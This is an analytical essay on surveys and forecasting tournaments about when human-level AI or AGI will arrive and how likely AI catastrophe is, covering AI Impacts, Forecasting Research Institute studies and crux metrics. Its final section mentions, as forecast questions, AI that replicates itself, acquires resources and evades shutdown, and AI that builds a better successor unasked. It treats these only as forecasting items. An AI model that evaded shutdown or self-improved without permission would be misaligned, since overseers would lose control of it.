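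The trend still holds, because AI Impacts used the same mixture of wordings in each round, so wording cannot explain why the dates moved. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. The surveys are better evidence of a shift toward earlier HLMI forecasts since 2022 than of when researchers expect HLMI.

### Choosing the headline

Most accounts of the surveys quote the HLMI date and leave out full automation. Grace (2022) acknowledged this problem when announcing the 2022 results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, describing her 37-year figure as "biasedly not including data" from the conceptually similar question about jobs. If she had led with that question, the headline forecast would have been full automation around the middle of the next century.

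Tom Adamczewski examined this choice, and the choice of how to average, in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis published by AI Impacts (2024). A rough calculation from the 2023 aggregate figures shows how much these choices matter. The calculation assumes that, for each question, the event has the same chance of arriving every year until it does. Curves built this way match the published 10% and 50% dates to within a year. Merging the two curves with equal weight gives a 50% date of about 2067, twenty years after the usual headline date. Weighting them by the number of respondents gives about 2057, because more than twice as many people answered about HLMI. AI Impacts decided how many respondents to allocate to each question, so a choice that has nothing to do with AI moves the merged date by ten years. The real curves probably flatten more after their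 midpoints, which would push both merged dates later.

Merging the answers makes sense only if the questions concern the same event. Anyone who thinks respondents took full automation to include adoption should quote both answers separately.

The method of averaging matters most for early dates. If one of ten researchers gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2027 and the other nine give it 1%, their average is 9.9%. A report would then say that researchers see about a 10% chance, even though the median, or middle answer, is 1%. The average is sensible if the one confident researcher might know something the others don't, but the median better describes ordinary opinion. A government that reads that experts put the chance at 10% should want to know whether most of them hold that view or a few hold a much stronger one.

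The effect on the 50% date can be smaller. In 2016 the averaged curve gave 2061. When Grace and colleagues compared their respondents' prediction with another survey's medians in the same paper, they gave it as 2057, apparently because they had switched to the median answer.

### Whether researchers came closer together

A shift to an earlier median forecast doesn't show how much researchers disagree. If the same news led every researcher to move their forecast 13 years earlier, the median would also move 13 years earlier, but the forecasts would be as far apart as before.

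Individual forecasts were far apart in 2023. With the questions about tasks and occupations pooled, a quarter of respondents gave a 50% date before around 2045, and at least a quarter gave one after 2120. Yet 44% of those whom Grace and colleagues asked thought their view on the date of HLMI hardly differed from the typical AI researcher's. Some of them may have been near the middle, but others probably didn't know how unusual their view was.

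The published charts are of limited help in tracking how disagreement among researchers has changed, because they show a random selection of individual curves around the average but don't measure the spread. The aggregate curve gives only indirect evidence. The gap between its 10% and 50% dates for HLMI shrank from 36 years in 2016 to 31 in 2022 and 20 in 2023, but the whole forecast also moved closer. The wait until the 10% date was a fifth of the wait until the 50% date in 2016 and a sixth in 2023, so the curve became slightly more spread out relative to the expected wait. The aggregate also mixes each person's uncertainty with the differences between people, so even a real narrowing could mean only that individuals had become more confident.

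Forecasts also differed by region. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia put HLMI 30 years away, while those who had been undergraduates in North America put it 74 years away, a gap of 44 years. In 2023, the Asian group's forecast was 11 years earlier than that of all other respondents combined. The gap has probably shrunk, but by less than the fall from 44 to 11 years suggests, because the 2023 figure compares Asia with all other regions rather than with only the most sceptical one.

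Separate samples can also hide changes in individuals' views. If half the field became more hopeful and the other half less so, the aggregate might not change. Surveying the same people again can reveal such changes, and Baobao Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the results, along with a new survey for which they contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. The 49 people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 put the 50% date at 2062 in the first survey and 2076 in the second.

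Over three years in which AI advanced, the date these people expected moved 14 years further off. Forty-nine people are too few to distinguish that from chance, particularly when rewording a question can shift the answer by 17 years. The result is still a reason for caution about inferring from the nearly identical HLMI dates in 2016 and 2022 that researchers hadn't changed their minds. Many may have changed them a good deal, in both directions, or newcomers may have offset growing doubts among more experienced researchers. The 2016 data count a little against the second explanation, because neither seniority nor citations predicted a researcher's date. The standing panel that began in 2025 avoids this ambiguity by questioning the same people repeatedly.

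### Who is missing

The survey covers people who publish, and the companies building the most advanced systems publish less than they used to. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks this probably left researchers at these companies underrepresented in the 2024 round. Academics have been the majority since the first round in 2016, when 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, with some in both. Zhang and colleagues compared those who answered in 2019 with those who ignored the invitation and found that respondents were more likely to be academics and were less cited.

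Whether this biases the date depends on whether company researchers think differently. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The academics were more sceptical that AI systems would set off explosive growth by improving themselves. Their scepticism was about what happens once AI can do AI research, and 25 interviews can't establish how common it is. But people who expect such growth have a reason to expect human-level AI sooner.

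Even a large correction for missing company staff would change the headline result less than the question wording does. If these staff should make up another 15% of the sample, and all of them gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2042, the aggregate probability for that year would rise from 50% to 56%. If the probability rises by about two percentage points a year, the average rate up to the 50% date in the 2023 survey, the 50% date would come three years earlier. Other gaps in the sample are smaller. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher. They expect HLMI earlier, so more replies from them would also have made the date slightly earlier.

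A survey can represent company researchers in proportion to their numbers, but it can't show whether their views deserve more weight than that. They see systems before anyone else does and know which experiments failed. But they also chose to work at companies whose plans depend on rapid progress, and many own equity in those companies.

Researchers outside the companies doubt that present methods will be enough. In a survey by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) for a 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Like the objections to current methods on the AI Impacts list, this is not in itself a forecast that AGI will arrive late.

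Some researchers evidently doubt that current methods will produce AGI but still expect it soon. In the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers reported by Playtech, 52.4% said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said that it already existed or would arrive within five years. Because these shares total more than 100%, at least 19 people must have given both answers. A few of them may have answered carelessly, but the others presumably expect the breakthrough soon.

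The widest gap between insiders and outsiders comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In a survey published in October 2026, 91% of its staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Staff may know more about what AI can do, and people who expect less of AI are less likely to apply for a job there. The two groups may also disagree about how much a human can contribute to a discovery that still counts as the AI's. HLMI requires AI to do every task, which is a far higher bar than making one discovery. Someone could agree with the 91% and still accept 2042 as the date for HLMI, so we can't infer from the 91% figure how much earlier Anthropic's staff would have put that date if AI Impacts had asked them.

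## A forecasting tournament in 2022 and a standing panel since 2025

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys answer alone and receive no reward for accuracy or for persuading others. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute offered money for both in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and debated one another's forecasts. About half were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists with a documented record of accurate short-range forecasts. The debate hardly brought the two groups' forecasts closer together, although the organizers had expected it to.

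Since 2025 the institute has also put questions to a standing panel every month, without a debate. The panel's experts and superforecasters give similar dates for AGI. The people and the questions differ from those in the 2022 tournament, so this doesn't show that three years of AI progress brought the two groups together after months of argument had failed to.

### How the tournament worked

Rose Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Those numbers are probably swapped, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI. Of the 80 experts, 32 specialized in AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general.

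The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again.

Organizers can pay forecasters for accuracy when a question resolves within a few years. They can't do this for an event in 2100, and nobody would be alive to be paid after an extinction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2022) proposed also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. The tournament used such a method, called reciprocal scoring, for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and those who predicted other people's answers best scored highest. The organizers also awarded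 prizes for good written arguments.

Reciprocal scoring relies on the idea that someone trying to guess a careful group's answer will usually do best by working out the right answer. Some evidence supports this. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to the method and scored others on actual outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group.

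But the method can't expose a mistake that everyone shares. Suppose one participant has a good reason to expect AGI by 2035 but knows that nobody else finds it convincing. She scores well by predicting that the others will give a low probability, and would score just as well if they were all wrong. In the tournament, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk, but this may not favor the sceptics. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

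### When the participants expected AGI

The tournament had two questions about when advanced AI would arrive. For one, AGI would count as having arrived when the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirmed that it existed. The other asked when a single system would meet four tests: passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answering questions well across many fields, solving interview-level programming problems, and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. After the tournament, the institute asked a third question, using a definition based on labor. Hadshar reports these medians:

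| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Year a system meets the four tests (90% interval) | 2060 (2035–2120) | 2046 (2029–2097) | 2046 (2029–2100) |
| AGI by 2070, labor definition, asked after the tournament | 13% | 25% | 20% |

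Some of these figures are based on very few responses. At most 32 superforecasters and 15 experts answered the question about Bostrom, and only five of those experts specialized in AI.

The labor definition required cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labor, or that changed the world as profoundly as such systems would. Under this definition, superforecasters gave a 13% probability by 2070 and experts gave 25%. Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2100 forecasts on the Bostrom question gives about 42% and 61% by the same year. OpenAI released ChatGPT while the institute was collecting the labor-definition forecasts, which should if anything have raised them. The stricter definition probably explains most of the drop, although the later survey also reached dozens of superforecasters who had not answered the Bostrom question. Experts gave about one and a half times the superforecasters'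 probability on the Bostrom question and about twice their probability under the labor definition.

The teams wrote summaries of their discussions. One team traced its members' disagreement to whether they were "projecting from very recent trends" or taking the long view. Members who expected AGI within a decade cited the language models of the previous year or two, while the others cited about 75 years of failed optimistic predictions.

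80,000 Hours objects that the superforecasters lacked expertise in AI. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a group of superforecasters who had studied AI more closely, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31%, compared with 1% in the tournament. But expertise may explain only part of the difference, because ChatGPT had come out by then and Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that passes a demanding version of the Turing test.

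### What they expected AI to do

The groups disagreed much more about catastrophe. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

The two groups' forecasts of extinction from any cause were 1% and 6%. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director at one point quotes these figures as forecasts of extinction from AI.

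Different expectations about when AGI will arrive can't explain much of this gap. The two groups put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 75% and 87%, but their estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of eight. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what happens once AGI exists.

In the survey after the tournament, the institute asked respondents to assume that AGI arrived by 2070, and the two groups still differed widely. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and the AI experts put it at 6%. Without that assumption, they had given 0.225% and 2% for extinction from AI, so the arrival of AGI seems to raise both estimates several times over. But the follow-up question did not specify AI as the cause, and 1% and 6% match the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause, so some respondents may have repeated their overall estimate.

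### Why so few people changed their minds

Participants wrote more than five million words. Avital Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that they disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning on the questions that had divided them most, such as extinction from AI. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that few people changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money for persuading others. That statement covers the whole tournament, so forecasts of AGI probably didn't converge much either, but the clearest evidence is about forecasts of risk.

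Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when embarrassing feedback on their accuracy is decades away. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only over the long term, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

This fits the explanation, but people who mostly know others who share their worry would make the same mistake about everyone else. The tournament's recruitment makes that plausible, since about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The evidence also covers only the worried side, although the superforecasters were just as slow to change their forecasts.

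Another possibility is that the participants did too little real arguing. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, who thought the organizers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

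McCluskey's main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. He pointed this person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the problem began to look solvable. He suspected that the person had other objections that never came up. A sceptic with five independent reasons for doubt can lose one and rightly keep nearly the same forecast, so an argument can succeed without noticeably changing the forecast. In 2023 the institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk to test whether deeper engagement would help.

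### Which forecasts had come true by 2025

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
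|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. The outcomes aren't independent, because rapid improvement in language models produced all four, and anyone who underestimated it would have missed on all of them. If they were independent, these likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence for trusting the experts' forecasts of AI. Because they share a cause, the four results together are stronger evidence than one but much weaker than four independent results.

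The groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Experts in other fields had sometimes expected too much progress. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. AI experts and energy experts both expected faster progress in their own field than superforecasters did, but only the AI experts were closer to the truth. The AI experts' accuracy may therefore be partly due to a general optimism among specialists about their own subject.

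Neither group did particularly well. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend either.

To learn whose long-range views deserved more trust, the institute compared forecasters' short-range accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. The accuracy score combined AI with subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, so it is an imprecise measure of skill at forecasting AI. The comparison also used estimates of risk, so it does not show whether more accurate forecasters expected AGI sooner.

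Some of the short-range questions could not have settled the long-range dispute because, as Morris says, experts and superforecasters often agreed about them while disagreeing strongly about extinction. If two people both expect a certain test score in 2030, seeing that score gives neither a reason to move toward the other's view on extinction.

### The standing panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. The institute also puts the questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Panelists usually explain their answers in writing.

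The panel's experts are a much broader group than the tournament's, and their forecasts differ little by profession. When the institute compared professions in pairs on questions about AI progress from the first three waves, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance. This seems to contradict the idea that people in industry expect faster progress than academics. But only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the result is weak evidence about the views of people at the companies building the most advanced systems.

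The panel answered its eighth set of questions between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Panelists then gave a date, assuming this would happen. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These quartiles describe the uncertainty in the median expert's forecast, not the spread of forecasts among experts.

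These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s rather than in 2050. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people.

The institute also repeated a question from the panel's first wave, nine months earlier, about how large AI's impact will be by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and 10 is a change comparable to the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, which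 narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17.

Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which these averages don't show. Fifteen percent of participants raised theirs by more than one point, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one point.

On some measures the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. Asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Both expected that at the end of 2026 the longest tasks AI could do at that success rate would take a person about three and a half hours. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened, but before the survey closed, a new measurement put it at just over three hours.

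### Forecasts of what other panelists will say

The panel decides whether a vague event has happened by asking the panelists. In the first wave, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Respondents predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest to reality at the end of 2030. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow progress.

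The institute first reported these figures as the chance of each scenario, but corrected its report after critics objected, including a commentator who writes as titotal. The figures are predicted shares of votes, not probabilities. An expert who is certain that the panel will split 28%, 49% and 23% will answer 23% for rapid progress, despite seeing no chance that it will be the most popular choice. Another expert might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose rapid progress and a 77% chance that nobody will. The second expert takes rapid progress far more seriously, but her expected share is also 23%, so the published figure doesn't show the difference between them.

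The same correction doesn't apply to the 80% for AGI in the 2026 wave, because the institute asked for the probability of a definite event, that a majority of the panel would agree AGI had arrived. But that event still depends on opinion, and the panel could agree before or after AGI actually arrives. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 and thinks the panel will take five years to recognize it should answer 2050. The panel's planned work also ends in 2028, so panelists must imagine its verdict for any later date.

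### Forecasts that depend on AI research milestones

People can also say in advance how a future event would change their minds. In 2025 METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, worked with the institute to ask eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would speed up threefold. This meant that "effective compute" would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines the computing power used with improvements in algorithms. If developers double the computing power and halve the amount needed for a given level of performance, effective compute grows fourfold.

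The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When the participants then assumed that by 2027 AI systems would outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so the gap fell from 12 points to 2.5.

Nearly all the movement came from the superforecasters. The experts either already expected AI to reach the milestone or thought reaching it would be little evidence of a speed-up. A superforecaster who gives a threefold speed-up an 8% chance overall, and 18% if AI reaches the milestone, can't consistently give the milestone more than a 44% chance. Above that, the overall figure would exceed 8% even if a speed-up were impossible without the milestone. So part of the original disagreement was probably about whether AI could soon do a month of research. Even if it could, both groups thought a threefold speed-up unlikely.

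Other milestones worked less well. Scores above human level on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would hardly have changed anyone's forecast, because many participants already expected them by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts making forecasts would consider a speed-up more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

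The superforecasters and experts remained far apart on how faster AI progress would affect society, whatever condition they were asked to assume. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster as severe as COVID and a halving or doubling of world energy use in one year. The superforecasters' median estimates were below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' were above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold speed-up raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions. The experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided on that and doubted that AGI would cause such upheaval so quickly.

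METR calls this a pilot and warns that some of its medians are fragile, because participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. With eight experts, replacing one or two could noticeably change a median. Participants were also predicting how people would change their minds, and people may react differently when the event happens.

### Whether events achieved what debate did not

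In 2022 the superforecasters' median date for a system that met the four tests was 14 years later than the experts'. In 2026 their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the olympiad result all came between the two forecasts. The superforecasters had underestimated AI by more than the experts had, so one would expect them to change their forecasts more.

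But both the question and the experts changed between 2022 and 2026. The 2022 question concerned four specific tests, while the 2026 question concerned the panel's judgment of nearly all non-physical work and assumed that AGI would arrive before 2100. The earlier change from the Bostrom question to the labor definition shows how much a new definition alone can change a forecast. Many tournament participants came from groups already concerned about existential risk, whereas the panel includes economists and policy specialists with no such background. The gap could have closed because the institute recruited less hopeful experts, even if nobody had changed their mind.

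The panel's two answers on AI's impact are better evidence, because the same people answered the same question. That gap halved in nine months without any organized debate. Events are the most likely reason, but the institute publishes its results, so panelists could also have changed their answers after seeing what others thought. The question is also about how much AI will matter by 2040, and someone can revise that answer without changing when they expect AGI.

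There is less sign that events have reduced disagreement about risk. When the institute asked a few tournament participants again in May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4, most kept their forecasts, according to Astral Codex Ten. METR's participants also stayed far apart on extreme events, even after assuming that AI progress had accelerated tenfold. A new system can show that a task was easier than someone thought, but it gives much less evidence about whether an even more capable system would be dangerous.

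## An adversarial collaboration between sceptics and the concerned, 2023

Some readers of the 2022 tournament suspected that its participants had argued too little, or had never heard the other side's best case. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents carry out together to find what divides them. For eight weeks, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI examined whether it will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither side moved much toward the other.

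The study covered timing as well as danger. The sceptics and the concerned both thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, but their estimates of when AI would displace humans as the main force in the world were four centuries apart.

### Who took part and how far they moved

An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and their reasoning had impressed the organizers or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organizers expected each of them to give a figure above 10%.

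The organizers recruited from opposite ends of the range of opinion, so the gap between the groups doesn't measure how divided the field is. The concerned participants also came through one network. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, suggested the first names, and others came from the wider effective altruism community. Eleven concerned researchers from elsewhere might have had different reasons and found different cruxes.

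The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, and other material on AI risk. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls they had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of the calls and stepped in when forum threads turned combative.

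| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five points, nearly all of it because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring, a reason unrelated to the sceptics. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had shifted some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing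 error. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell, so whether their forecasts rose or fell overall depends on the average used.

The study had no comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without debating, so the only evidence of the debate's effect is the reasons participants gave. They attributed very little to the debate.

### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the groups had not engaged with each other's arguments, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they differed in outlook on matters well beyond AI.

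The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. In a survey at the end, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought it very hard to kill everyone, distrusted theory without real examples, and expected people to notice dangers in time to respond. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants thought it very hard to give AI the right goals, expected competition to make developers careless, and believed progress was outpacing forecasts.

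The match was not perfect. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's arguments omitted the first one on that group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics were also much more likely than the concerned group to name caution as one of the best arguments for concern, meaning that people should prepare for terrible outcomes even if they are unlikely. This argument supports acting on a small probability but is not evidence that the probability is large.

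The sceptics also put in more hours, with extra reading and question sessions with experts on AI risk, so the study tested more thoroughly whether the case for concern persuades sceptics than whether the sceptical case persuades the concerned. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned, six were satisfied and three were not. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against a failure of engagement "moderate" in the body of the report and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" fits better, since they accept that a person can summarize an argument without fully understanding it.

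Scientists who have tried adversarial collaboration also often report no clear change of mind. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars asked said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of them had run new studies together and learned when each theory held. The participants in the AI study had no experiment to run, so they could only agree on what to look for by 2030. To do that, they needed a way to tell a good crux from a bad one.

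### How to measure a crux

Suppose a concerned person gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a sceptic gives 1%. Both consider a warning sign that might appear by 2030.

| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Chance that the sign appears | 40% | 10% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if it appears | 29% | 5.5% | 23.5 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 14% | 0.5% | 13.5 points |

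*Value of information* measures how much one person expects to learn from the crux. In percentage points he expects to move by 7.2 on average and she by only 0.9. The study used a logarithmic scale instead, on the grounds that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. On this scale, the uncertainty in a forecast p is

H(p) = −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

which is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50%. Write U for the catastrophe, C for the crux, and P(U|C) for the probability of catastrophe if the crux occurs. Then

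value of information = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))]

or the person's uncertainty now minus the uncertainty they expect to have once they know the answer. Dividing by H(P(U)) gives the share of their uncertainty that the answer should remove. In the example this is about 3% for him and 11% for her. She would move by less than a point on average, but she had little doubt to begin with.

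An alarming crux can have no value on this measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's published data and code, *adversarial collab*, include a sceptic called Eve, who put the chance of catastrophe at 3%. She saw a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but she would have kept her catastrophe forecast at 3% whether or not such an attack happened.

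*Value of discrimination* measures how far the answer should bring two people together. In the example, the gap becomes 23.5 points if the sign appears and 13.5 if it doesn't. Averaging these requires a single probability that the sign will appear, and the two people disagree about that. At 25%, halfway between their figures, the expected gap is 16 points, three fewer than now. The sign would widen the gap, so the expected narrowing comes from the more likely case, in which the sign doesn't appear and he becomes less worried.

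Those three points exist only because the two disagree about the sign. Weighted by his own 40%, his two later forecasts average 20%, as they must. Weighted by the compromise figure of 25%, they average 17.75%. Hers average 1% at her own 10% and 1.75% at the compromise. In general, if he gives the crux probability c, she gives it s, and the compromise is w,

expected narrowing = (c − w) × (his forecast if yes − his forecast if no) + (w − s) × (her forecast if yes − her forecast if no)

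which here is 0.15 × 15 + 0.15 × 5 = 3 points. If they agreed about the crux, c, s and w would be equal and both terms would vanish, however strongly each of them would react to it. The formula assumes that he remains the more worried of the two in both cases. If one of them overtook the other, the expected gap could only be wider than the formula gives, so agreement about the crux would still not narrow it.

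The study's own calculation differs in two details. It finds the compromise by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives 21% here, and it measures the distance between forecasts a and b as

D(a, b) = (a − b) × [log(a/(1 − a)) − log(b/(1 − b))]

Value of discrimination is the present distance minus the expected distance, which is weighted by the compromise probability. These formulas reproduce the figures that Rosenberg and colleagues give for individual pairs. In the invented example, the crux is expected to remove 23% of the disagreement on the logarithmic scale, compared with 18% when distance is measured in percentage points and the compromise probability is the same. The two forecasts would be closer on the logarithmic scale if the sign appeared, because the ratio of his forecast to hers would fall from twenty to about five.

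### What 2030 could settle

The organizers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four questions, one of them about economic growth up to 2070. The table shows some of the questions that resolve by 2030. Its last column gives the median change in disagreement across all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

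| By 2030 | Chance: concerned, sceptics | Concerned group's risk forecast if yes, if no | Sceptics' risk forecast if yes, if no | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.10% | Falls 5.4% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.20%, 0.12% | Falls 2.1% |
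| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software better than itself at writing AI | 10%, 2% | 30%, 20.7% | 0.21%, 0.10% | Falls 1.6% |
| The US adopts a set of proposed AI policies | 65%, 15% | 20%, 22.9% | 0.10%, 0.10% | Rises 7.1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.10%, 0.10% | Rises 10.3% |

The most useful crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. It was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting both ten-minute and one-hour versions of the question.

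For the median pair, whom the study calls Yael and Blake, the initial gap was 22.7 percentage points. Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance and would move from 22.9% to 30.5% if it occurred and to 19.4% if it did not. Blake gave it a 15% chance and would stay close to 0.2% in both cases. Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap afterwards at 21.5 points, apparently by applying the 5.35% reduction on their logarithmic scale to the gap in points. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7. By either calculation, the best crux found in eight weeks of work would be expected to close about a twentieth of the gap, and nearly all of the change would be in Yael's forecast.

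The answer to the same question should remove 23% of the disagreement between Riley, who gave the finding a 55% chance, and Flint, who gave it 1%. The formula gives a much larger reduction for this pair than for Yael and Blake because Riley and Flint differed far more about the crux.

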